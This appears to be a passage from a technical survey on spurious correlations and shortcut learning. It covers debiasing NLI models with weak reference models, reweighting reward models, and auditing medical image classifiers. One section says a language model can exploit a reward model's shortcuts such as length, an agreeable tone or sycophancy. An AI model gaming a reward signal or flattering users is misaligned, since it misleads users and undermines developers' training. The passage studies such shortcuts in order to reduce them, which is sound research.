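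Someone who doesn't know the cue cannot tell from the ranking whether to repeat the hard examples or prune them. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DROP* that existing pruning methods can also produce highly biased classifiers. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), the source of the difficulty score, describes high-scoring examples as often noisy or difficult. In its experiment with correct labels, removing the highest-scoring examples gave no benefit when half of the data remained.

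### Cues in a handful of examples

A network can learn a cue from even fewer examples. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or faint noise, to a few training images of one class. They added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the probability the network gave that class rose by more than 0.1, the threshold for ten classes. With the strongest noise pattern, one to three marked images among 50,000 or more training images were enough to raise this count significantly.

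This test is more sensitive than Mulchandani and Kim's, because the probability of a class can rise by 0.1 without changing the prediction. Accuracy on test images with the pattern began to fall more clearly at around 10 to 100 marked images. Accuracy on unmarked test images hardly changed. It stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% across all the networks trained on handwritten digits, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

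Yang and colleagues also tested natural cues in NICO++, whose photographs show objects in contexts such as autumn, grass or water. They removed one context from the training data and put back a few pictures of a single class in that context. In five of nine trials, ten such pictures significantly increased the number of other objects the network assigned to that class.

They describe an earlier case in which a training set of faces included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier then gave "Tony Blair" a higher probability for any picture with a pink background. The training set might not have shown anyone else against pink, in which case no example would conflict with the cue. The picture of Blair was correctly labeled and could have a low loss.

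Held-out scoring would not find the cue either. A network trained without the only picture that contains the cue would not learn to rely on it, so the cue would not cause any misclassifications. A researcher could find the cue by adding a pink background to other pictures and checking whether the predictions change, but only after thinking to test pink backgrounds.

Adding random noise to the inputs and penalizing large weights more strongly each reduced the effect without much loss of accuracy, though neither removed it completely. Two methods for making a trained network forget particular examples were ineffective, even though Yang and colleagues knew which examples to delete.

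### Fully aligned data and BiasEdit

There can also be no training examples that conflict with the cue, for example if every young person in a data set is a woman and every old person is a man. Upweighting, pruning and influence scores can change how much each picture counts, but they cannot add the missing pictures of young men and old women.

Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, create the missing pictures with an image editor. The method has five steps:

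1. Use a model that describes images in words to extract keywords from every training picture, such as "male", "tie" and "glasses".
2. For each class, keep the keywords that make the class more probable, and discard the name of the class itself.
3. Choose the remaining keyword that gives the most information about the class.
4. Edit each picture twice with written instructions, once to change the cue and once to change the class. A picture of a young woman becomes one of a young man and one of an old woman.
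5. Train a classifier on the original and edited pictures together.

The third step uses mutual information, H(Z) − H(Z | W), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Z is whether a picture belongs to the class, and W is whether it has the keyword. Suppose half of the people in a data set are young, and the keyword "woman" appears for 95% of the young people and 5% of the old. The keyword gives 0.71 bits of information about the class, out of a possible 1.

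Seo and colleagues report that the method performs well even when every training picture is aligned. It does not need conflicting examples because it finds the cue through word counts instead of errors. It uses the class name, which a person supplied, to distinguish the core feature from the cue.

A keyword that gives information about the label may not name a spurious cue. "Wrinkles" could give as much information about age as "woman" does, but wrinkles are part of what makes a person look old. If the method chose that keyword, it would edit away evidence that the classifier should use. A person could catch this by reading the chosen keywords, which is much quicker than inspecting thousands of pictures. The method also works only if the describing model's output includes the cue, and it might leave out a thin line or a faint pattern of noise.

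Mutual information can also miss rare cues. Seo and colleagues use it partly to exclude keywords such as "snow" that appear in a single picture, because they carry little information about the class as a whole. In a data set of 10,000 pictures with two equally common classes, the mutual information between such a keyword and the class would be only about 0.0001 bits. The pink background behind Tony Blair would score similarly low, even though the classifier learned it from one picture.

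## Text classifiers and reward models: a weak model as the reference

Many cues in language data are so common and simple that even a poor model learns them, unlike the pink background behind Tony Blair, which was too rare for most methods to find. In 2020, three groups of researchers used a deliberately weak model as the reference, so that it would learn little except these cues.

They worked mainly on language inference, the task in MNLI. Besides the negation words, MNLI has another well-known cue, word overlap. If two sentences share many words, the second usually follows from the first. The HANS test set checks for reliance on this cue with 30,000 pairs of sentences that have high overlap. In half of the pairs the second sentence does not follow ("the cat caught a mouse", "the mouse caught a cat"), so a model that used only the overlap would get 50% right.

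*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) had already used a biased reference model on this task, a hand-built linear classifier. But its features, such as the share of words in the second sentence that also appear in the first, were designed by hand, so someone had to know the cue beforehand.

### Three ways to keep the reference weak

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, made the reference model weak by limiting its training data. They trained a copy of their main model, BERT, on 2,000 of the 392,000 training pairs and used it to score the rest, which it could not have memorized. They wanted the copy to classify 60% to 70% of the unseen pairs correctly and to be more than 90% confident in most of its predictions. In a trial with an artificial cue, a model trained for only one pass through 5,000 pairs usually gave its chosen label a probability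 of about 0.4, which leaves little difference in loss for ranking the pairs. Training for several passes through fewer pairs made the model confident.

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, instead limited the size of the reference model, which had 4 million parameters compared with BERT's 110 million, but trained it on all the data. It reached 67% accuracy on MNLI, compared with 84% for BERT. On HANS, it correctly classified 99.8% of the pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, but only 0.4% of those in which it does not, so it relied almost entirely on word overlap between the sentences.

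Even a small model can learn more than spurious cues. In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) first trained a small model alone and froze it. The main model then did poorly, sometimes close to chance. They think the small model had learned valid ways of doing the task, which the main model then avoided. Training both models together, with a constraint that discouraged them from learning the same patterns, gave better results. However, they tuned the method on data in which the cue no longer predicted the correct answer.

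Sanh and colleagues found the same danger when they increased the reference model to 41 million parameters. The main model then got 97% of the HANS pairs right when the second sentence does not follow from the first, but only 3% when it does. Its accuracy on MNLI was 28%, below the 33% expected from guessing. It had apparently learned to reverse the overlap rule. Testing only the pairs on which the cue fails would have missed this problem.

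### Reweighting and product of experts

Let p_b be the probability that the weak model gives to the recorded label, and p_d the probability from the main model. Reweighting multiplies the main model's loss on each example by 1 − p_b:

loss = −(1 − p_b) log p_d.

An example that the weak model classifies correctly with confidence therefore counts for almost nothing. A product of experts instead multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, rescales them to add up to 1, and applies cross-entropy to the result:

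loss = −log softmax(log p_d + log p_b), evaluated at the recorded label.

Only the main model learns during this training, and researchers use it alone afterwards. Memorization-aware training later used a similar addition of logarithms.

The two formulas treat a conflicting example differently once the main model gets it right. The table shows how much one example changes the main model's output in a two-label task.

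| Weak model's probability for the recorded label | Main model's probability | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.68 |

In the last row, the main model is already 90% confident in the right answer. This example now has little effect on training under reweighting, but it still has a large effect under the product of experts, because the main model has to outweigh the weak model's confident error. This helps explain how a reference model that is too good can cause the main model to reverse its rule.

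### Results on HANS

In Utama and colleagues' experiments, ordinary BERT scored 61.5% on HANS. Their weak reference raised this to 68.6% with reweighting and 68.5% with a product of experts. Reference models built with prior knowledge of the overlap cue gave 69.2% and 67.9%, so not knowing the cue made little difference. Accuracy on MNLI itself fell from 84.5% to 80.7% with the product of experts.

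Later results from Sanh and colleagues show that such an average can hide a drop in accuracy on one half of HANS. Their product of experts raised accuracy from 26.7% to 56.4% on the hard half, where the second sentence does not follow from the first, but lowered it from 98.1% to 81.1% on the easy half, where it does. The average over both halves rose by about six points, similar to the gain of Utama and colleagues. Adding some ordinary cross-entropy to the loss recovered most of the lost accuracy on MNLI and on the easy half of HANS, but reduced accuracy on the hard half to 41.4%.

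Some HANS scores are also optimistic because HANS has no development set and researchers selected their models on the test set. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports a gain of 4.4 points from a product of experts with a known cue, with models selected this way. Utama and colleagues instead tuned their weak model on training data alone.

### What the weak model's confident errors contain

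Sanh and colleagues also read 1,000 training pairs on which the weak model was confidently wrong. In 43% of them, it had predicted a contradiction, and the second sentence contained a negation word. In another 43%, it had predicted that the second sentence follows from the first, and the two shared at least five words. Together, the two known cues could account for 86% of these errors.

The error set of Just Train Twice on MNLI was far less informative, since only about 3% of its examples conflicted with the negation cue. But it held nearly a third of the training data, while Sanh and colleagues took only the most confident errors of a much weaker model. A short list of confident errors seems more useful than a complete error set for someone who wants to work out the cue by reading examples.

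The 86% is still weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers were looking for these two cues, long sentences often share five words by chance, and the breakdown has no category for wrong labels. But the researchers also noticed, without looking for it, that negative words such as "dull" and "boring" in the second sentence often went with a prediction of contradiction.

A weak model also misses many conflicting examples. Utama and colleagues trained ten weak models on different samples and tested them on the pairs a simple overlap classifier gets wrong. They still got 56% to 59% of these pairs right, compared with 79% to 85% of the pairs the overlap classifier gets right. One further run learned nothing and guessed at random.

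### Reward models and the pairwise loss

A reward model scores answers that a language model has written. Developers use the scores to train the language model, or to choose the best of several answers. If the reward model has learned a shortcut, the language model can learn to exploit it. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists long answers, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right) among the shortcuts that reward models learn.

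The training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer was preferred. If r_w is the score of the preferred answer and r_l that of the other, the loss is

−log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, as in a classifier with two labels, and any higher loss means the model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

Suppose the prompt asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and vinegar. One answer says in 10 words that the mixture gives off toxic gas, and the other explains in 210 words that it is harmless. The recorded preference is for the short answer. A reward model that gives one point per hundred words scores the answers at 0.1 and 2.1, so the difference is −2 and the loss is 2.13. If the long answer had been correct, the loss would have been 0.13. If the model also gave three points for a correct answer, it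 would score the short one at 3.1, and the loss would be 0.31.

Length is usually a much weaker cue than the background in Waterbirds. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports how often the longer answer was preferred in three data sets about images: 67.8% of the time in RLHF-V, 59.8% in VLFeedback and 31.5% in POVID, where the shorter answer usually won. A model that knew only which answer was longer, and gave it a 67.8% chance of winning as in RLHF-V, would have a loss of 1.13 when the shorter answer won and 0.39 when the longer one did. The losses for the gull and the sparrow in a forest were 4.15 and 0.02, so a length cue separates the examples far less clearly.

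### A reference model that cannot see the image

Li and colleagues studied reward models for questions about images. They wanted to identify when a model judges an answer from the text alone, so they trained a second reward model from the same starting weights on the same pairs, but without the images. The second model has as many parameters as the main one, so it is weaker only because it lacks the images.

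The text-only model was almost as accurate as the ordinary one on new pairs from the data set it was trained on: 85.4% against 87.1% on VLFeedback, 99.5% against 100% on POVID, and 85.5% against 87.0% on RLHF-V. When Li and colleagues balanced the test pairs by length, the text-only model's accuracy fell only slightly, so length was not the main cue. In POVID, the worse answers are good answers with false details added, and a model can learn to recognise typical added details without checking them against the image.

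The main model and the text-only model train side by side. The weight of each pair in the main model's training is

text-only loss / (text-only loss + main loss),

which is the relative loss from *Learning from Failure* in a new setting. If the text-only loss is 2.13 and the main loss is 0.31, the weight is 0.87. If the text-only loss is 0.13 and the main loss is again 0.31, the weight is 0.29.

Li and colleagues trained a model on each data set and tested it on the other two. Average accuracy over these six tests rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on pairs from the training source fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. With models of 2 and 4 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, the gains were 6.4 and 6.8 points.

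The new reward models were also better at choosing among 64 answers from a language model. On one benchmark, answers picked by the ordinary model trained on RLHF-V scored 39.9, below the 43.4 without selection. Answers picked by the new model scored 44.5.

To show that ordinary models depend on the shortcut, Li and colleagues split the shifted pairs by whether the text-only model got them right, then compared the ordinary models' accuracy on the two groups. The gap averaged 39.5 points. Some of it would exist without any shortcut, because pairs that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. The rise in accuracy on shifted data is therefore stronger evidence that the models depend on the shortcut.

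The method also needs a person to decide which part of the input to remove. Text is legitimate evidence when an answer contradicts itself or ignores the question, but the weighting also reduces the influence of pairs with such answers.

### DynaCF: editing the answer

A reward model can rank a pair of answers correctly because the better answer has bullet points. The loss is then low, and neither a weak reference model nor ranking by loss shows whether the main model used the bullet points or the content. Changing the text can show this.

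In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) looked for single words that mattered much more to a classifier on one data set than on another, and then replaced them with near-synonyms. In one product review, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned the prediction from negative to positive.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, apply a similar test to reward models during training:

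1. Before training, use fixed rules to make versions of each preferred answer with different formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases, but the same content.
2. During training, compute the lead m of the original preferred answer over the rejected one, and the lead m′ of each edited version.
3. Calculate the sensitivity s, which is the average of |m − m′| plus a penalty μ times the share of edited versions with a negative lead.
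4. Give the pair the weight 1 − s, or 0.1 if that is larger.

For example, if a preferred answer with bullet points leads by 2.0 and a plain version of it leads by 1.4, the sensitivity is 0.6 and the weight is 0.4. Li and colleagues' method gives more weight to pairs on which the shortcut fails, whereas DynaCF gives less weight to pairs on which the model relies on the shortcut, even when their loss is low.

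The penalty can work against this aim. In the bleach example, the length-only model already ranks the short answer below the long one. An edit that changes nothing would still leave a negative lead, so the pair would get the full penalty and lose weight, even though the model could learn from it that length is a poor guide.

On the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where surface features are less reliable, DynaCF raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Guessing would give about 50%, so the smaller model went from being misled to performing at chance. Accuracy on the easy part hardly changed.

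The timing of the test mattered a great deal. The table shows the smaller model's overall accuracy on RM-Bench.

| When DynaCF measured sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 69.0% |
| Once, before training | 66.4% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 67.7% |
| Throughout training | 73.1% |

Frequent updates did harm with Just Train Twice. The difference may arise because a model stops making an error once it has learned the example, even if it still relies on the shortcut, while an edit tests what the model relies on at that moment. Liu, Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may sometimes remove useful content or leave some of the cue in place. They also edit only the preferred answers.

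### Selective Tie Learning

Instead of reweighting the existing pairs, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, add new ones. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in a spurious feature, such as a safe answer with emojis and the same answer without them. Each answer is equally likely to be the recorded winner, so the average loss for a score difference of m is

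−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and the pair then has no effect on training. If the scores differ by 2, the loss is 1.13 and training pushes them together.

Training on every possible tie is expensive, so Moya and colleagues estimate how much each one would reduce the model's reliance on the cue. They measure this reliance, E, by the average squared score difference due to spurious features. The influence of a tie is

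A = (1/N) ∇E · H⁻¹g,

where N is the number of ordinary pairs, g is the gradient of the loss on the tie, ∇E is the gradient of E, and H⁻¹ is the inverse of the same kind of curvature matrix as in self-influence. In a linear simulation, the estimate had the right sign for 99.8% of ties.

The calculation takes a lot of compute for a large model. A rule that needs less picks the ties with the largest score difference in either direction. Moya and colleagues prove that this rule is the best on average among rules that use only the score differences, if the spurious differences between answers follow a suitable normal distribution.

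The rule that takes less compute is equivalent to ranking the ties by loss, since the loss on a tie grows with the size of the score difference. High loss on a tie is a reliable sign of a shortcut because the two answers have the same content, so only the spurious feature can explain the difference in score. The answers in an ordinary pair differ in many other ways as well.

They tested the rule by training a small language model directly on preferences, using its own probabilities as scores. In one task, the model recommended hotels, and fields such as the building's age were spurious cues. In the other, the safe answers in the training data usually had more emojis. The table shows accuracy on test pairs in which the cue favored the wrong answer.

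| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest score differences |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

The advantage shrinks as the number of ties approaches the whole pool, so the main benefit is needing fewer ties. Moya and colleagues controlled the cues in both tasks and knew exactly how to remove them. They leave open how to make reliable ties from natural data, where changing the length or tone often changes the quality too.

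All the methods for reward models need some idea of the cue:

| Method | Sign of a shortcut | Response | What a person must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only reference | The text-only model fails where the main model succeeds | Raise the pair's weight | The part of the input to remove |
| DynaCF | The lead changes when the answer is edited | Lower the pair's weight | Rules for editing |
| Selective Tie Learning | Equally good answers get different scores | Add the tie to the training data | A change that affects only the cue |

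Ye and colleagues need even more, since their method penalizes correlations between the score and a list of named features.

### Pairs with no right answer

Natural data also contain pairs on which people disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the dataset records one person's choice. A perfect reward model would give A a probability of 0.6. Its loss would be 0.51 if that person chose A and 0.92 if they chose B. The perfect model would appear to make an error on 40% of such pairs.

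The loss of 0.92 is close to the length-only model's loss of 1.13 on RLHF-V pairs where the shorter answer won. Ranking by loss would so mix pairs where the shortcut fails with pairs where the person whose preference was recorded was in the minority.

This differs from a wrong label because there may be nothing to correct. Anyone who knows birds can correct a sparrow labeled as a waterbird, but a second reader who prefers the other answer has only added another opinion. People may also disagree about whether a feature is spurious. For example, length is partly a sign of quality to someone who wants a thorough explanation.

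The accuracies that Li and colleagues report do not measure how common such disagreement is. An AI system judged the pairs in VLFeedback, the worse answers in POVID contain deliberately added errors, and people made RLHF-V by correcting faulty answers. The ordinary model's 13% error rates on VLFeedback and RLHF-V could come from unclear preferences or from the model's own mistakes.

Several independent votes on each pair would help separate the causes. Suppose nine out of ten people prefer the short answer about bleach, while the length-only model gives it a probability of 0.12. The average loss over the ten votes is 1.93, and the lowest that any model could achieve is 0.33, so 1.60 of the loss is avoidable. If the votes split five to five and the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the average loss is 0.69 and none of it is avoidable. Ranking pairs by avoidable loss would keep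 pairs from reaching the top just because people honestly disagree about them, although pairs that are hard for the model would remain there.

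## Auditing systems whose errors have other causes

Several votes on each pair of answers can show how much of a reward model's loss is avoidable, but not what causes it. An auditor of a deployed system has the same problem, and usually knows less than the researchers who ranked Waterbirds pictures by loss, who already knew that the background was the cue. A hospital whose diagnostic software misses some patients doesn't know whether the cause is a spurious cue, bad records or blurred scans.

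High-loss records are not evidence of a shortcut, because some records will rank highest whether or not the model uses one. Suppose a binary classifier uses only core features, gives its chosen label a probability of 0.9 on each of 1,000 scans, and is right on 900 of them. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but the 100 scans it gets wrong each have a loss of 2.30 and rank highest.

### What the auditor needs

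Calculating a loss requires less access to the system than other tests do, but the auditor still needs each record's correct label and the probability the system assigned to it. If the system returns only a decision, the auditor can separate the errors from the correct answers but cannot rank the records within either set.

| What the auditor has | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Recorded labels and the system's decisions | Counting errors |
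| The probabilities behind the decisions | Ranking records by loss |
| The original inputs | Checking labels and looking for cues |
| The ability to run the system on new inputs | Editing a cue to see whether the decision changes |
| The training data | Measuring how well a cue predicted the label, and training reference models |

With labelled records of a system's use, including its inputs and predicted probabilities, an auditor can find where errors are concentrated and whether they correlate with a suspected cue. If the system did not train on these records, it cannot have memorized them, which is an advantage over ranking the training examples. But without the training data, the auditor cannot check whether the system trained on too few examples of some kind of input.

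Labels collected during use can also depend on the system's own decisions. Suppose a patient has a collapsed lung, but the software puts the chance of one at 5%, so the hospital does no further tests and records the patient as healthy. The loss on that record is 0.05, so this dangerous error ranks near the bottom. To find such errors, the auditor needs labels from another source, such as later diagnoses or a fresh reading of a random sample of scans.

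If the cue still predicts the label in deployment, records where the two disagree will be rare. With the proportions of the Waterbirds training set, an auditor would need about 5,200 labelled pictures to get 200 landbirds on water, and about 17,000 to get 200 waterbirds on land.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Murali and colleagues' network detected collapsed lungs much better in patients who already had a chest drain. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar gap for networks trained on up to 24,000 chest X-rays from CheXpert.

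Two data science students with no experience of medical images labelled the drains. They worked independently, then reviewed the images they disagreed on and discarded any they could not agree on. Each test set had 300 images with a collapsed lung and 300 without, and only the share of collapsed lungs with a drain varied between sets. The table shows the AUC (0.5 is chance) after training on 24,000 images. The NIH images come from a different collection, which the researchers did not use for training.

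| Collapsed lungs with a drain | CheXpert images | NIH images |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None | 0.767 | 0.655 |

More training data did not remove the gap. On CheXpert, the difference between the top and bottom rows was 0.104 with 4,000 training images and 0.080 with 24,000. The gap matters because doctors have already diagnosed the patients with drains, and the network does worst on patients who still need a diagnosis.

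A ranking by loss would probably place scans of many of these undiagnosed patients near the top, but a person might not see why. The scans all lack a drain, and a chest X-ray without one looks normal in that respect. The drain would be easier to notice if the person compared high-loss and low-loss scans of patients with the same diagnosis.

The difference in AUC is not conclusive evidence of a shortcut. Patients with drains may have had more severe collapses, which could be easier to see. The test sets also lacked scans with a drain and no collapsed lung, where reliance on drains would cause false alarms.

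### Wrong labels in one group of patients

A model can also do worse on one group of patients because that group's training labels are less accurate. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, describe an experiment, first published in 2023, that tested this on eleven pairings of a medical image dataset with a patient attribute. In each, the researchers relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. They trained ten networks on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested all of them on the original labels.

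The harm from the wrong labels depended on how easily a network could tell the groups apart. The researchers measured this by training other networks to predict the group. These networks' AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. The wrong labels caused no statistically significant drop in accuracy when the AUC was below 0.9. Above that, accuracy fell for the mislabelled group, and it fell further the easier the groups were to tell apart.

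Jones and Glocker explain this with the formula

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) p(a | x),

where x is the image, y is the label, and the sum is over the groups a. Suppose 60% of patients with a certain kind of scan are sick. In the mislabelled group, the training labels record only 45% of them as sick. A network that can recognise the group learns a probability of 0.45 and predicts "healthy". A network that cannot tell two equally common groups apart learns the average of 0.60 and 0.45, which is 0.525, and still predicts "sick".

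A ranking by loss can hide labeling mistakes if the auditor's records contain them too. If the model's learned probability that a sick patient is sick is 0.45, the loss is 0.80 when the patient is correctly recorded as sick and 0.60 when the patient is wrongly recorded as healthy. The wrong record ranks below the correct one, so an auditor who checked labels only at the top of the ranking might miss the problem.

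Testing for a cue could also lead an auditor to the wrong remedy. The network uses signs of the patient's group, so changing those signs in an image could change its prediction. But it uses them because the labels in one group are less accurate, so the remedy is to correct those labels.

Jones and Glocker distinguish three sources of bias in such data:

- The disease looks different in different groups, for example because doctors in some places scan patients at a later stage.
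- The disease is more common in one group, for example because of unequal access to healthcare.
- The labels are less accurate in one group, for example because software extracts diagnoses from reports in several languages and makes more mistakes in one of them.

Errors with different causes may need different remedies. Researchers have argued that opposing causal explanations can fit the same training data equally well. The auditor therefore needs to know how people collected and labelled the data.

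### An accuracy gap between men and women

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex than for the other. Researchers had tried balancing the data by sex and altering sex-specific regions of the images, without success. Later work found that the model predicted disease from chest drains and heart monitor wires, which were not equally common in men and women. When researchers balanced the test data by these objects, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

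Alloula and colleagues recreated the problem in four data sets. In the chest X-ray data set, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the spurious cue was a pacemaker. The cue matched the label in 95% of the training images of one sex and 80% of those of the other. An ERM model was 89.8% accurate on validation images with the same correlation, but 65.9% accurate on test images without that correlation.

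On the validation images, accuracy differed by 11.6 points between the sexes and by 5.8 points between patients with and without a pacemaker. An auditor with only these images would probably have suspected sex first. On the test images, the differences were 5.2 points for sex and 22.0 for the pacemaker.

They then tried several ways of dividing the training data into groups. The table shows the results for the attribute that played the role of sex, averaged over two training methods, group DRO and sampling equally from each group.

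| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the worse group | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Sex and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Cue and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Cue, sex and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Grouping by sex did no better than grouping at random, even though the accuracy gap was between the sexes. Both were slightly worse than ERM, but by less than the variation between runs. Across all the experiments, test AUC ranged from 0.14 below ERM's to more than 0.10 above it, depending on the choice of groups.

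Balancing by sex fails here because each sex already makes up half of the data and the disease is equally common in both, so the cue still agrees with the label in 87.5% of the images. Balancing by cue and label makes the cue uninformative. An auditor who finds a gap between two groups should therefore report it, but should not recommend retraining on those groups before finding the cause.

The chest X-ray studies all tested models that researchers had trained for the research, and in two of the studies the researchers had created the problem themselves. The studies are good evidence that different causes can produce similar gaps, but they don't show how often each cause occurs in systems that hospitals use.

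### Whether people recognise a cause from examples

Slice discovery methods search automatically for subsets of the data, or slices, on which a model does badly. Some use the model's errors and the labels, some use recorded attributes such as age, and others cluster the examples by the model's internal features. A person then has to work out what the examples in a slice have in common.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues note that clustering works only if the important subsets are separate in the model's features. When they plotted their own network's features in two dimensions, the cases of collapsed lung with drains overlapped with those without, so clustering might not have separated them. A correct slice can also be uninformative because, as Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, it may be unclear whether the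 slice's errors come from one cue, several cues or a lack of evidence for the task.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people detect a spurious cue. They planted a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They then added the cue to images that a trained model had assigned to other classes, and counted the model as relying on the cue only if more than 85% of these predictions switched to the cue's class.

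Two hundred people then judged whether a model that recognised dog breeds was ready for use. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. Some saw only the model's predictions, while the others also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- heat maps of the image regions that mattered to a prediction
- scores for how much a prediction depended on concepts chosen in advance
- a ranking of the training images that had most influenced a prediction

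None of the explanations helped participants detect that the model relied on a cue unless the researchers had mentioned possible cues. Even then, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible cues. In a separate test without participants, heat maps sometimes suggested that a model relied on a cue when it did not.

This is discouraging for an auditor who hopes to recognise an unknown cue by looking at examples, but the study ranked training images by their estimated influence on a single prediction, not by loss, and its participants did not compare errors with correct answers. Researchers who could make that comparison have sometimes noticed unexpected cues. Yang and colleagues found the green leaves behind the insects by inspecting clusters, and Sanh and colleagues noticed words such as "dull" in their weak model's errors. These are successes reported by experienced researchers, so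 they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary auditor would succeed.

### Grouping images by shortcut region

If the auditor already suspects an attribute such as sex, heat maps can help locate where in an image the model finds evidence related to it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares the heat maps of three models: the one under audit, a reference model trained for the same task on data balanced by the attribute, and a model trained to predict the attribute. If the audited model uses a shortcut related to sex, its heat maps should resemble those of the model trained to predict sex in ways that the reference model does not explain.

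They combined the heat maps over the whole data set, which can hide a cue that appears in different places in different images. The 2026 method compares the maps image by image:

1. Divide each image into a grid, and rank the squares by their importance to each of the three models.
2. Remove the part of the audited model's ranking, and of the attribute model's, that the balanced model's ranking predicts.
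3. Correlate what remains of the two rankings to get the image's shortcut alignment.
4. Swap the roles of the balanced and attribute models to get its task alignment.
5. Sort the images into eight overlapping groups according to which squares contribute to the two correlations.

One group from the CelebA hair colour task was easy to interpret. Of its ten most typical images, nine showed men and eight showed blond people, and the model misclassified nine of the ten.

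To test whether the groups help find errors, Achara and colleagues measured each group's error rate on half of the labelled test images and used it to predict the risk of error on the other half. The table shows the percentage of all errors found in the 20% of images with the highest predicted risk. Choosing images at random would find about 20% of the errors. The table also shows the results of ranking images by low task alignment alone or by high shortcut alignment alone. The first figure in each cell is for a vision transformer and the second is for a 50-layer convolutional network.

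| Data set | Suspected attribute | Shortcut groups | Low task alignment | High shortcut alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 63.5 / 59.3 | 64.8 / 63.5 | 36.5 / 35.0 |
| CheXpert (fluid around the lungs) | Sex | 57.1 / 40.2 | 60.8 / 43.0 | 27.8 / 25.1 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 48.1 / 73.8 | 46.2 / 79.5 | 29.8 / 36.7 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue) | Hospital | 43.4 / 46.2 | 55.3 / 53.6 | 17.1 / 19.7 |
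| ISIC2019 (skin cancer) | Image source | 40.2 / 31.5 | 44.2 / 34.5 | 20.7 / 18.8 |

The groups contained many more errors than a random selection, but ranking by task alignment alone did better in nine of the ten cases. Shortcut alignment did no better than chance on the tissue and skin images. The method seems to find errors mainly by detecting that the audited model uses different regions from the balanced model, whether or not those regions relate to the suspected attribute.

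These percentages are not comparable with those from a ranking by loss. With two labels, every error has a higher loss than every correct answer, so the top 20% by loss contains all the errors if the model's error rate is below 20%. But unlike the loss, the predicted risk can be computed without labels, so it could help an auditor decide which unlabelled images to check first.

The method also needs a recorded attribute, enough data to train two more models, and labelled images to measure each group's error rate. The images it selected overlapped by only 26% to 53% between models trained independently on the same data, so a single image's rank is unreliable.

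### UNMASK: testing cues in text

Someone has to think of a cue before testing it, and *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model for this step. The model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains the pattern. For MultiNLI, it proposed 625 patterns. The researchers kept ten, including word overlap and negation words, after removing duplicates, faulty programs and patterns that did not reliably predict a label.

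They then tested whether two trained models, BERT and RoBERTa, used these patterns:

- The screening test takes examples that contain the pattern but have a different label from the one it points to. It checks whether the model predicts the pattern's label more often on these than on examples without the pattern.
- The editing test has a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. The pattern passes if the probability of its label falls by more than three points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

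All ten patterns passed the screening test for both models, but the editing test confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. An auditor who relied on screening alone might have blamed four patterns that RoBERTa did not use.

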